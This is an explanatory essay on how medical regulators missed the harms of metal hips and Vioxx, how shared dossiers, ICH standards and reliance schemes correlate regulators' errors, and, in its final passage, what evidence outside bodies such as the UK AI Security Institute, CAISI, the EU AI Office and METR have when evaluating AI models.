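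By the time DePuy recalled both versions in August 2010, about 93,000 people had received one. The joint registry for England and Wales, which tracks hip and knee replacements, found that 12 percent of the resurfacing hips and 13 percent of the XL hips had needed replacement within five years. Under British guidance at the time, no more than 10 percent of hip implants were supposed to need replacement within ten years.

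Both reviews failed together, and for the same reason. Neither the notified body nor the FDA's 510(k) reviewers had results from a long trial in patients, because neither set of rules required one. The harm showed up in registries, above all in Australia, where DePuy withdrew the hip in December 2009. Elsewhere such monitoring was patchy. The British regulator acknowledged that devices could spread "without any organised monitoring" of results, according to *Europeans are left to their own devices*, and the United States had no national joint registry.

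Full American approval does not always require a trial in patients either. Dhruva and Redberg (2012), in *Medical Device Regulation*, give the example of Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The FDA approved it in 2004 as a change to an earlier wire, without a clinical trial. The new wire tended to break, and some patients received painful, unnecessary shocks. The manufacturer, Medtronic, stopped selling it in 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide.

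In 2016 the FDA finally required full approval for metal-on-metal total hips, but by then surgeons had almost stopped using them.

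## Why regulators missed the heart risk of Vioxx together

The metal hips reached patients because neither European nor American reviewers had results from a long trial. But the FDA received a trial of the painkiller Vioxx in 8,076 people thirteen months after approving the drug. Patients on Vioxx had more than twice as many heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events as patients on an older painkiller. Regulators in other countries soon knew this too, but Vioxx stayed on sale for another four years.

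### A painkiller meant to spare the stomach

The American company Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to be gentler on the stomach than painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen. Those older drugs block the enzymes COX-2, which drives pain and swelling, and COX-1, which helps protect the stomach lining, so people who take them for years can develop ulcers and bleed. Vioxx blocked COX-2 and mostly left COX-1 alone. Doctors call drugs of this type coxibs.

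The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999 (Berman, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*). British sales began the same day, and Canada and Australia approved the drug that year. The approvals were so close together that no regulator could learn from another country's patients, and they all depended on Merck's own trials. More than 80 million people eventually took Vioxx (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*). Merck earned over $2.5 billion a year from it.

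The trials in Merck's original application were too short and too small to reveal a heart risk. Merck relied on about eight of them for its claims about the stomach. Three lasted six weeks, two lasted six months, and the three that ran for over a year didn't use the highest dose. If 1,000 patients took another painkiller for six weeks and had clotting events at the rate of naproxen users in a later trial, 0.7 per 100 patients a year, they would have about 0.8 events. If Vioxx doubled that rate, 1,000 patients taking it for six weeks would have about 1.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

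The FDA's reviewers wrote that there were too few cardiovascular events to draw meaningful conclusions and that the risk needed more study, according to Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, but the agency still approved the drug.

The patients in the trials were also unusually healthy. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that the design of the Vioxx trials excluded most people with heart, stroke or kidney disease. But in Western Australia in 2000, 68.8 percent of patients aged 65 and over on arthritis drugs also received heart or blood pressure medicines.

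### The VIGOR trial and the naproxen explanation

Merck ran the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research trial (VIGOR) to prove that the drug spared the stomach. People with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, for a median of nine months. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000.

Li, the agency's statistician, reviewed them over the next six months and agreed in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* that Vioxx was easier on the stomach: 56 patients on it had an ulcer, bleed or perforation, compared with 121 on naproxen. But 45 patients on Vioxx had a serious clotting event, compared with 19 on naproxen, so the risk was 2.37 times as high on Vioxx (95 percent interval 1.39 to 4.06). In groups of about 4,000 patients each, those on Vioxx had 21 fewer of the most dangerous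 stomach complications and 26 more serious clotting events.

Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Clots form when blood platelets clump together. Aspirin stops this, which is why doctors give it to heart patients, and Merck said that regular doses of naproxen did the same. If so, Vioxx had only failed to protect the heart. The rival explanation was that Vioxx caused clots. COX-2 also helps the body make prostacyclin, which keeps blood vessels open and platelets apart, and Vioxx suppressed prostacyclin without stopping platelets from clumping. VIGOR could not show which explanation was right because it had no placebo group.

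For Vioxx to be harmless, as Merck's explanation required, naproxen would have had to prevent 58 percent of clotting events, by a rough calculation. It would also have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, which were about five times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen. Aspirin prevents perhaps a third of heart attacks in people at high risk.

In the same file, Li also found that 28 patients on Vioxx had dropped out because of high blood pressure, compared with 6 on naproxen, and that 19 had developed heart failure, compared with 9. An effect of naproxen on platelets would not explain a difference in blood pressure.

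Merck did have evidence for its position. Its own account, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), cites large studies in which Vioxx showed no discernible extra risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. The placebo trials included some in people with early Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems. Shari Targum, who reviewed heart safety for the FDA, was unconvinced and wrote that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory that it was protective. Berman makes a weaker argument, that naproxen cannot have protected anyone because events in its group kept mounting during the trial. A cumulative count would rise whether or not naproxen was protective.

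In February 2001 the FDA put the question to a panel of outside advisers. Merck's briefing for the panel, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), described VIGOR as a trial designed to give definitive proof of stomach safety. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the panel, saw an unequivocal increase in heart attacks, strokes and deaths, but he thought the data suggested at least some protection from naproxen and urged caution about overstating the risk. Later that year he co-wrote a paper that questioned the heart safety of Vioxx's whole drug class. When the panel considered whether to ask for more research, another member remarked that further studies are always warranted. According to Berman, the panel gave the FDA no guidance on requiring any.

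Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS that there had been "very little evidence" for the naproxen theory. She said the agency's position after the meeting was that it did not know what had caused the difference.

### Four years of warnings

| Date | Regulator | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines | Told doctors that coxibs do not restrain platelets, while some older painkillers may |
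| April 2002 | FDA | Put the VIGOR results on the label, with a caution about heart patients |
| 2002 | Health Canada | Issued an advisory and then a similar caution |
| July 2002 to April 2004 | EMA and European Commission | Reviewed all the coxibs and kept them on sale with stronger warnings |

None of these steps took Vioxx away from any group of patients. The British wording, quoted in GPnotebook's *COX-2 inhibitors (lack anti-platelet activity)*, leaned toward Merck's explanation by suggesting that some older drugs might benefit people at risk of clots. In the United States, the FDA approved Vioxx for more uses, adding rheumatoid arthritis in 2002, then juvenile arthritis and migraine in 2004.

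The American label changed 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results, partly because the FDA's legal powers were weak. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA could not order a company to run a safety trial of a drug already on sale or to rewrite its label, so it had to negotiate. But Merck wanted a milder stomach warning and permission to sell Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis, and the FDA could have withheld both until the company agreed to a trial with heart attacks as the main outcome.

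Europe is the better test of a second review because it took a fresh look at the drugs. In July 2002 France asked for a review of all the coxibs, including their effects on the heart. The companies answered three rounds of written questions and appeared in person in September 2003, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Etoricoxib*. That November the expert committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. It recommended particular caution for patients with a history of heart problems, according to the European Medicines Agency (2004). The Commission made the decision binding in late April 2004, five months before Vioxx left the market.

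In Australia, 250,000 to 300,000 people were taking Vioxx when sales ended. Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom write in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (2004) that regulators in Australia and overseas had been prepared to accept the naproxen explanation. On 7 September 2004, Merck faxed Australian doctors a letter reassuring them about the drug's effects on the heart.

### The trial that ended sales

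Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004 because of results from APPROVe, a trial testing whether the drug prevented bowel polyps from coming back. About 2,600 people took 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo for up to three years. In the Vioxx group, 3.5 percent had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 percent on placebo. The comparison group took no naproxen, so Merck's earlier explanation, that naproxen protected the heart, could not account for the difference.

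*Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), a memo by two FDA officials, notes that heart risk in the two groups in APPROVe did not begin to differ until about 18 months. In VIGOR, which used double the dose, the groups differed after about two months. A year-long placebo trial at the ordinary dose might therefore have found no added heart risk.

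Estimates of the total harm vary with the assumptions. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply the excess in APPROVe, 16 events per 1,000 patients, by 80 million users to get a potential 1.3 million extra events. That is almost certainly too high because it assumes every user faced the full excess, which built up over as much as three years, and many users took Vioxx for much less time. Langton and colleagues suggest several thousand in Australia. Their estimate rests on the same assumption, but it may also miss some harm because ordinary arthritis patients have weaker hearts than the people in the trial.

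### When the evidence was strong enough

To work out what regulators could have known, two later analyses added up the trial results in the order they became available. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) counted heart attacks in 18 randomised trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, naproxen or another painkiller in patients with arthritis and similar conditions. In 2009 other researchers pooled individual patients' records from Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 people, and counted deaths and clotting events together. In the table, 1 means no difference in risk, and the brackets give the 95 percent interval.

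| Evidence up to | Heart attacks, Vioxx against any comparator | Deaths and clotting events, Vioxx against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| June 2001 | | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| December 2001 | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) | |
| April 2002 | | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

Jüni and colleagues also combined 11 observational studies of naproxen and found that its users had 14 percent fewer heart attacks (range 1 to 25 percent). Even a 25 percent reduction would make a harmless drug look only 1.33 times as risky as naproxen, which is below the lower end of VIGOR's interval, 1.39. They concluded that Vioxx "should have been withdrawn several years earlier".

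That verdict is somewhat too confident for the end of 2000. The analysis had only 52 heart attacks by then, and VIGOR probably supplied nearly half. The ratios that Berman quotes imply 4 heart attacks on naproxen and 20 on Vioxx, including three that the published article left out. The 2.30 estimate therefore depends heavily on the one trial whose interpretation was disputed. Jüni and colleagues found little sign that the risk depended on the comparator, but with so few cases their test could easily have missed a difference. Observational studies may also understate naproxen's protective effect in people who take it twice a day without fail, as VIGOR's patients were supposed to do.

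The placebo analysis avoids the naproxen question. Its result for December 2000 is worrying but compatible with no effect, and six months later the estimate had fallen to 1.35. The interval first clearly excludes 1 in April 2002, the month the FDA changed the label. In both analyses, re-testing the data every few months also raises the rate of false alarms above the usual 5 percent. A regulator doing this for every drug would have had other drugs to suspect besides Vioxx, while the researchers already knew which drug had turned out badly.

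The evidence gave regulators ample reason by February 2001 to demand a heart trial and to steer heart patients to other drugs. By the spring of 2002 they could have shown a higher heart risk than placebo if somebody had pooled the trials. Withdrawing Vioxx in 2000 would have been defensible because it had many substitutes, but the data were not strong enough to require it.

Regulators could also have looked for evidence that did not come from Merck. Medical records were more promising than side-effect reports, which were a poor tool for detecting a harm as common as heart attacks. Moslemzadeh and colleagues later used British family doctors' records to compare 3,218 Vioxx users who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. With three years of data, until about May 2002, current users had 1.46 times the risk of past users. A second method gave a ratio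 of 3.94 with two years of data.

The earlier signal deserves less trust because it came from the second method, which compares each patient's use of Vioxx just before the illness with the same patient's use some months earlier. When a drug is new, patients will usually have taken less of it in the earlier months, whether or not it harms their hearts. This inflates the ratio most soon after launch, which may be why it fell to 1.83 over the full period. The first method gave 1.18. Records would probably have confirmed the danger at about the same time as the pooled trials, but from a separate source and without a naproxen group to argue about.

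### A signal that everyone saw

Regulators noticed the heart attacks. Li wrote of "clear evidence" of a higher risk than with naproxen, and France raised the heart risk in its request to the other European countries. But the agencies all kept the drug on sale with a caution while the cause remained uncertain.

By Woodcock's account, the FDA remained undecided about Merck's explanation. The British bulletin was more favorable to it, as were the Australian regulators, according to Langton and colleagues. The difference hardly mattered to patients, because the agencies did much the same thing whether or not they were persuaded.

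The regulators all relied on evidence from Merck, which had run VIGOR, the reassuring placebo trials and the first pooled analyses, and had proposed the theory that reconciled them. No placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks existed. Merck wrote a protocol for a study of heart outcomes in 2002, but the polyp trial revealed the risk first. Another national review of the same file would also have lacked such a trial, as Europe's did after sixteen months of questions. The regulators' failures were correlated because they shared evidence, and agencies that could have pressed for the missing trial bear part of the blame.

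A separate review of the same data could still find harm. In January 2002 the Therapeutics Initiative, a drug assessment group at the University of British Columbia, analysed the VIGOR data that the FDA had posted online (*COX-2 inhibitors update*, 2002). The group counted every serious event, whatever the cause. Vioxx had reduced complicated ulcers by 0.5 percentage points but increased all other serious events by 1.9 points, so it had done more harm than good.

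This approach made the naproxen dispute less important. An arthritis patient choosing between the two drugs would do better on naproxen whether Vioxx damaged the heart or naproxen protected it. Targum had made a similar point to the FDA a year earlier. The main weakness is the dose, because few patients were meant to take 50 milligrams every day, and Li had warned against applying VIGOR's results to everyone. Still, the bulletin shows that once the regulators' own file was public, an outside reader could use it to reach a different conclusion. The Canadian group had no power over the drug, and Health Canada, which did, added a caution to the label.

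### Where regulators parted over the next coxibs

After APPROVe, agencies that had acted almost alike began to disagree. *Decisions by regulatory agencies* (Furberg, 2007) reports that the FDA's advisers voted 32 to 0 in February 2005 that the three coxibs approved in the United States raised the risk of clots. European regulators barred all coxibs for patients with heart disease or a previous stroke (Healio, 2005). The FDA instead put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on both coxibs and older prescription painkillers. Jenkins and Seligman reasoned that large trials had not clearly shown the coxibs to be worse than the older drugs.

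Furberg calls both agencies half right. The older painkillers differ greatly in clotting risk. In placebo comparisons, high-dose naproxen had little effect on clotting events (ratio 0.92, interval 0.67 to 1.26), while high-dose diclofenac raised the risk by about 63 percent.

That difference matters for etoricoxib (Arcoxia), which Merck developed as a successor to Vioxx. Some European countries had authorised it by July 2002. In February 2005 the EMA barred its use in patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, heart disease or a previous stroke, but left it on sale. Australia also allowed it. Merck applied to the FDA in December 2003. In April 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 1 against approval because of the heart risk, and two weeks later the agency refused it and asked for more evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Merck (2007) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's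 *FDA rejects Merck's Arcoxia* (2007). Etoricoxib was then on sale in 63 countries, The Washington Times (2007) reports.

Merck's main defence was that etoricoxib was no worse for the heart than diclofenac. In one trial of about 7,100 patients, the ratio of heart risk on etoricoxib to that on diclofenac was 1.07, and a larger programme of trials also found no difference. But if diclofenac causes heart attacks, matching it does little to show that etoricoxib is safe. The choice of comparator had again confused the debate, this time in the new drug's favour.

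The American refusal does not count as a catch, because by 2007 the heart risk of coxibs was already well known and was on the European label. The two regulators disagreed about whether warnings and restrictions made that risk acceptable, as they had with the obesity drug rimonabant. The European approach relies on doctors not prescribing the drug to heart patients. The FDA's refusal ensures that those patients don't get it, but also denies it to people with healthy hearts who are prone to stomach problems.

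The argument about the heart risk of lumiracoxib (Prexige), made by the Swiss company Novartis, turned out not to matter. A trial of about 18,000 people compared the drug with naproxen in one half and ibuprofen in the other. Its clotting risk was 1.44 times that of naproxen and 0.79 times that of ibuprofen, but neither difference was statistically significant. Patients on lumiracoxib took the same dose in both halves, yet they had almost twice as many events in the naproxen half as in the ibuprofen half (1.1 against 0.58 per 100 patients a year). Jenkins and Seligman thought this might be partly due to the trial's design, which assigned patients within each half separately.

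In August 2007 Australia's regulator, the TGA, cancelled lumiracoxib's approval after eight reports of serious liver reactions, including two deaths and two liver transplants. The FDA turned the drug down in September, and in December the EMA recommended withdrawing it throughout the EU because of liver damage. The Australian reports were public before the FDA's refusal, so most of the credit belongs to the doctors who sent them. Those reports helped to end sales in many other countries within four months.

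## Shared dossiers, common standards and reliance on other regulators

The regulators that approved Vioxx in 1999 shared both Merck's trials and a testing standard. A few years earlier, American, European and Japanese officials had agreed on how many people should usually take a new long-term medicine before approval, and for how long. Such agreement on test requirements and file formats, called harmonisation, saves companies from repeating studies for each country, but it can also leave every regulator with the same gap in its evidence.

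### Who sets the standards

Most of the common standards come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Regulators and drug industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded it in 1990 as a conference, and regulators from Canada, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Britain and other countries joined later. Industry associations still sit on the council and help draft its guidelines, but only the regulators adopt the final text. Companies pay for the studies the guidelines require, so they have a reason to keep the requirements modest, though they also know which trials are feasible.

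ICH guidelines are not laws, and each regulator decides how far to follow them. Australia's TGA adopted the guideline on patient numbers except for its last section, which lets companies send some safety data late. According to the TGA's *ICH Topic E1 Population Exposure*, the agency wants all the data at the start because it has legal deadlines for its decisions.

ICH also designed the Common Technical Document, the standard format for a dossier, which has five modules. The first contains the forms and proposed label for each region, and the second contains the sponsor's summaries of the last three. The third covers chemistry and manufacturing, the fourth covers the animal and laboratory studies, and the fifth covers the human trials. Apart from the first module, a company can send largely the same file to every regulator that accepts the format.

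A fixed format helps reviewers notice what is missing. Merrell could arrange its four volumes on thalidomide however it liked, but a modern dossier has a set place for studies of reproduction, and a reviewer will notice if it is empty. The drawback is that reviewers in every country start from the same interpretation, which the company writes in the second module. If the company has a persuasive explanation for an awkward result, as Merck did for the heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, all the reviewers will read it in much the same words.

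### Fifteen hundred patients

ICH guideline E1 covers drugs that people take for more than six months, continuously or on and off, to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. EMA's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug in all, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. Companies can test more people than this, and some do.

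When no cases of a harm appear among n patients, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If a drug harms each patient with probability p, the chance that none of the n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n.

| Group under E1 | Patients | Risk still possible if no cases appear |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the drug | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
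| Six months of treatment | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year of treatment | 100 | 3 in 100 |

The last row matters most for a drug that people will take for decades. Suppose a drug damages the kidneys of one patient in 100, but only after ten months. The chance that none of the 100 long-term patients shows the damage is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If a million people then took the drug for a year, about 10,000 would suffer kidney damage.

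The same calculation applies to rarer harms, such as one that strikes one patient in 1,000 soon after starting the drug. The chance that a file of 1,500 patients contains no case is about 22 percent, and then no agency that receives the file would see one. If three agencies each required 1,500 different patients, the chance that all three files lacked a case would fall to about 1 percent. One shared file of 4,500 patients would lower the chance equally, and all three agencies would see any case it contained.

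Reviewers may overlook a common harm, such as heart attacks, even when the file contains cases. According to the guideline, long studies often have no comparison group treated at the same time, which makes it harder to tell whether the drug caused an event.

E1 also lists exceptions in which companies may need larger trials, such as when a drug offers only a small benefit, when related drugs have caused a particular harm, or when the drug might add to an illness that is already common. The last exception fits Vioxx and heart attacks well. The standard therefore allowed for a bigger trial, but some regulator had to insist on one.

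Separate national standards might have protected patients better in one respect. A company that wants to sell its drug everywhere has to satisfy the strictest regulator, and the others can then read the extra data. That advantage largely disappears once regulators agree on a common number, though nobody knows whether their separate standards would have been higher. The guideline itself describes the figure of 100 patients for a year as "to a large extent a judgement" that takes account of practical considerations.

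Some differences remained in the 1995 text. The United States and Japan wanted the one-year data before approval, while Europe would accept it afterwards. Japan would consider as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to monitor patients after launch.

### Rats and rabbits

Thalidomide changed the standard tests, and those changes protect patients in every country that follows them. ICH adopted its first guideline on reproductive testing, S5, in June 1993. The current version, EMA's *ICH S5 (R3) Guideline on detection of reproductive and developmental toxicity* (2020), recommends testing most conventional drugs on the embryos of two species, usually rats and rabbits. These studies, together with tests of fertility and of the young after birth, should cover a full life cycle, from conception in one generation to conception in the next. Merrell's study of women in late pregnancy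 would have left most of that cycle untested.

The second species is included because tests in rats and mice have missed some drugs that cause birth defects in people. The guideline's annex lists thalidomide as a reference drug. Thalidomide did not reliably cause malformations in rats, although high doses killed embryos. In rabbits, 4 of 38 fetuses had rotated or flexed limbs at a dose of 60 milligrams per kilogram, and 15 of 25 had them at 180. The lower dose gave the rabbits about three times the exposure a person gets from a single 50-milligram tablet.

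Theunissen and colleagues trace the two-species rule to the thalidomide disaster and conclude that testing in both species is more likely to detect a harmful drug than testing in either alone. This benefit doesn't require a second regulator. A sponsor today would normally have to test rabbits as well as rodents, which answers the sceptics' point that the usual rodents would not have revealed thalidomide's danger.

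Under S5, one species is usually enough for vaccines, and a clear finding of malformations in one species at doses close to the human dose can make the second test unnecessary. A drug that harms human embryos but not those of rats or rabbits would still get past every regulator that relies on these tests. But reviewers no longer have to think of asking about pregnancy, as the FDA's reviewers did in 1961, because companies know that the dossier must cover it.

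### The work that agencies still do separately

Regulators can still disagree when they review a common file. In February 2026, the EMA's expert committee turned down two programmes that the FDA had approved and recommended three treatments that the FDA had declined, according to BioCentury's *EMA’s CHMP recommends three new orphan drugs, rebuffs two FDA-approved programs* (2026). Some of the difference comes from how each agency reviews the same data.

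The FDA expects companies to send individual patients' trial records in electronic form, and its statisticians routinely rerun the main analyses and add their own. The EMA can demand the same records but does not receive them by default (Rueckbeil, 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*). Companies usually send it summaries or PDF lists of patients instead, according to the EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. A reviewer with only the sponsor's tables can check whether they make sense, but one with the full records can also count side effects differently, put back patients the sponsor left out, or look at a group the sponsor never analysed.

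The EMA has been testing this approach since 2022. Its *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey, 83 percent of participants saw some added value in having patient-level data from the start. They said it could reveal patterns not visible in the summaries and answer questions that the agency would otherwise have sent to the company. The benefit was greatest for complicated dossiers and for drugs with a disputed balance of benefits and risks. Expertise varied among the national agencies that do the EMA's assessments, and they needed more programmers and statisticians.

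The survey measured opinions about five applications, so it is weak evidence that the extra analysis improves decisions. Taking part was also voluntary, and a company with something to hide was unlikely to volunteer. By December 2025 the pilot had selected 13 applications, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026). Some were for copies of existing biological drugs or for changes to drugs already on sale. The EMA approves roughly 40 new drugs a year, so its reviewers still decide most cases without a full reanalysis.

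This should change by the end of the decade. The European Parliament gave final approval to a new pharmaceutical law on 25 November 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. The European Commission's proposal for the law provided for patient-level data with every new application. The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026) schedules the move to routine submission for 2026 to 2028. In *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, Psarelli (2025) told companies that the agency would save deeper analysis for selected cases, such as complex dossiers or uncooperative applicants.

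Reanalysis cannot expose convincingly invented data. Merrell's made-up monkey would have passed through any statistical program along with the real ones. Inspectors can still use odd patterns at one clinic to decide where to look, though, and 93 percent of those surveyed considered the data useful for choosing which trial sites to visit.

Since 2019, the FDA and the European Union have been able to rely on each other's routine inspections of drug factories. That frees inspectors to visit plants that neither side has seen. It also removes second inspections like the American one at PIP's factory, although the agreement covers medicines, not implants.

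The agencies also use outside experts differently. The FDA can refer a drug to a panel of outside advisers, which normally meets and votes in public. The agency may ignore the vote, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The EMA's committee, made up mostly of experts from the national regulators, consults other specialists in private. The FDA's public meetings give other regulators an early record of independent doctors' concerns, as when a panel voted unanimously against rimonabant.

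### Thirty-six cancer approvals

Cancer drugs are a useful case for seeing how much of a later regulator's review is new. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a study by researchers in South Korea and Japan, covers all 36 uses of new cancer drugs that the FDA was first to approve, on preliminary evidence, from 2019 to 2023. It tracks later approvals in Europe, Australia and Japan and compares the regulators' published reviews.

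| | Europe | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later approvals compared | 28 | 18 | 15 |
| Used the same pivotal trials as the FDA | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Of these, analysed a different group of patients | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Of these, used a different cut-off date for the data | 21 | 8 | 7 |
| Median days from the FDA application to the local one | 45 | 362 | 350 |
| Median days of review | 419 | 388 | 238 |

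The trials provided limited evidence. Of the 39 that the FDA relied on, 34 had a single arm, with every patient receiving the drug and no comparison group. All but one analysed fewer than 200 patients. None used survival as its main measure, and 37 used the share of patients whose tumours shrank.

European reviewers usually had a later data cut-off than the FDA, typically by about six months. The extra data can show whether tumours started growing again, and some side effects appear only in that period. In 11 cases the European reviewers also accepted a broader group of patients than the FDA had. The Japanese regulator often looked separately at the patients treated in Japan, and in a few cases it had additional trials run there.

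The agencies almost never changed the main measure of success. None of these reviews was well placed to find out whether a drug that shrinks tumours also helps patients live longer. Following the same 150 people for six more months, without a comparison group, would not settle that question either. The later reviews added some separate judgement and a little separate evidence, but they shared the first reviews' largest weakness.

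The comparison includes only drugs that the later regulators approved, so it cannot show how often they kept one off the market. By January 2025, Europe had not approved 8 of the 36 uses, Australia 16 and Japan 21. The researchers could not tell which of these a regulator had refused, which were still under review and which no company had submitted.

### Relying on another regulator's work

In five of the 18 Australian cases, the TGA's analysis used the same patients, main measure and cut-off date as the FDA's. The researchers think this fits an Australian scheme that lets the TGA base its assessment mainly on a trusted foreign regulator's report. The scheme is a form of reliance, in which one regulator gives weight to another's assessment in place of part or all of its own.

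In its 2021 guidance on reliance, the World Health Organization recommends that the relying regulator remain responsible for its own decision and confirm that the product is the same one the first regulator assessed. Some forms of reliance keep more of the second review than others.

| Scheme | What the regulators share | What each one still does |
|---|---|---|
| Project Orbis, which the FDA launched in 2019 for cancer drugs | Companies apply to several regulators at about the same time, and the reviewers exchange assessments and discuss problems | Makes its own decision and writes its own label |
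| Access Consortium (Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland) | The agencies divide up the dossier, and each assesses a part that the others then check | Makes its own decision and handles local questions |
| Australia's route for comparable overseas regulators | The TGA starts from a foreign regulator's report | Carries out a narrower assessment of its own |
| Britain's International Recognition Procedure, in use since 2024 | The British regulator starts from an approval by a trusted regulator, such as the FDA or the EMA | Checks the product, the label and the safety plan, and can refuse |

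Under all four arrangements, each regulator keeps its legal power to refuse. In Project Orbis, the regulators review at about the same time, which removes most of the advantage of deciding later, but several teams still read the data. In the Access Consortium, fewer people read each part of the dossier in full. The British procedure, which aims for a decision in 60 or 110 days, relies mostly on the first regulator's judgement but could still keep the advantage of deciding later.

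The Australian cases did not show faster reviews, which are the usual argument for these schemes. The five that matched the FDA took a median of 394 days to review, against 382 for the others. Five cases are too few to conclude much, and the figures include time spent waiting for companies to answer.

The better argument for reliance is that reviewers are scarce. Suppose a small agency receives 40 applications a year, four of them for dangerous drugs, and a larger regulator has already approved 20 percent of the dangerous ones. If the two agencies' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the small agency would catch one of the larger regulator's misses about once every three years by reviewing all 40 applications in full. If it fully reviewed only the ten most doubtful, and these included three quarters of the larger regulator's misses, it would catch one about every four years with a quarter of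 the work. If it chose the ten at random, it would catch one only about every twelve years.

Many poorer countries have no realistic alternative to relying on foreign reviews, because they lack the staff to assess a modern dossier. Relying on a careful review is a large improvement on registering products without judging their safety. However, a mistake by the first regulator then spreads to countries that had no part in it.

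The regulator that others rely on has to be dependable. BioCentury reports that in early 2026 the FDA refused to accept Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, then reversed itself. A country that relied on the FDA would have had to choose which decision to follow. Merrell pointed to thalidomide's wide use in Europe, but West Germany and Britain had no assessment of the drug that anyone could rely on. A modern reliance scheme would at least require approval by a regulator with the power to refuse it.

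Reliance can also make approval more lenient. A country might accept any drug approved by at least one of three trusted regulators, without further checks. If each regulator independently misses 20 percent of dangerous drugs, the chance that at least one approves a dangerous drug is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, compared with 20 percent if the country followed only one of them. The country would also get almost every good drug, because all three regulators would rarely refuse the same one by mistake. In practice regulators' errors overlap, so the chance is lower than 49 percent, and schemes like the British one include further checks.

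In late 2007, for example, a country that looked only for an approval of rimonabant could have cited Europe's, even though the American regulator's advisers had voted against the drug. A regulator that relies on others' decisions can reduce this risk with little effort by asking the company where else it has applied and what happened there. A refusal or a withdrawn application elsewhere is a good reason to make a drug one of the few that get a full review.

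## What separate evidence AI oversight bodies have

Drug regulators can rely on one another partly because every dossier must contain the same kinds of studies. Nobody has agreed on what a file on an advanced AI model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, should contain. The outside bodies that examine these models see very different evidence. Some can test the product themselves, which drug reviewers rarely do, but the developer usually decides which version they get, when they get it and how much of their findings they may publish.

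### Four bodies and what they see

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models before their developers release them. The minister Chris Elmore told MPs on 3 December 2026 that it still does this for the most capable models, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). This testing depends on developers' cooperation. In September Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, declined to submit its latest model, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review the leading models.

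The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the US government has asked for first access to new ones. CAISI needs no agreement to test models that anyone can download, including those from several Chinese companies. In 2025 it evaluated models from one of these companies, DeepSeek.

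The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, starts with developers' documents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the office on request.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has no legal authority, but it has published the most detailed outside assessments because companies have let it see internal data. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal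 AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received desks and company equipment.

METR also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European office. That spreads scarce expertise, but if METR's methods miss something, the public bodies may miss it too.

### Running tests as well as reading them

An evaluator with access to a model can test it on thousands of tasks. If the model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing, while one who runs 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem. A drug company would need 30,000 patients to have the same chance of seeing an equally rare side effect, ten times as many as in a large phase 3 trial. The larger number of tests is an advantage only if the tasks resemble what people will do with the model after its release.

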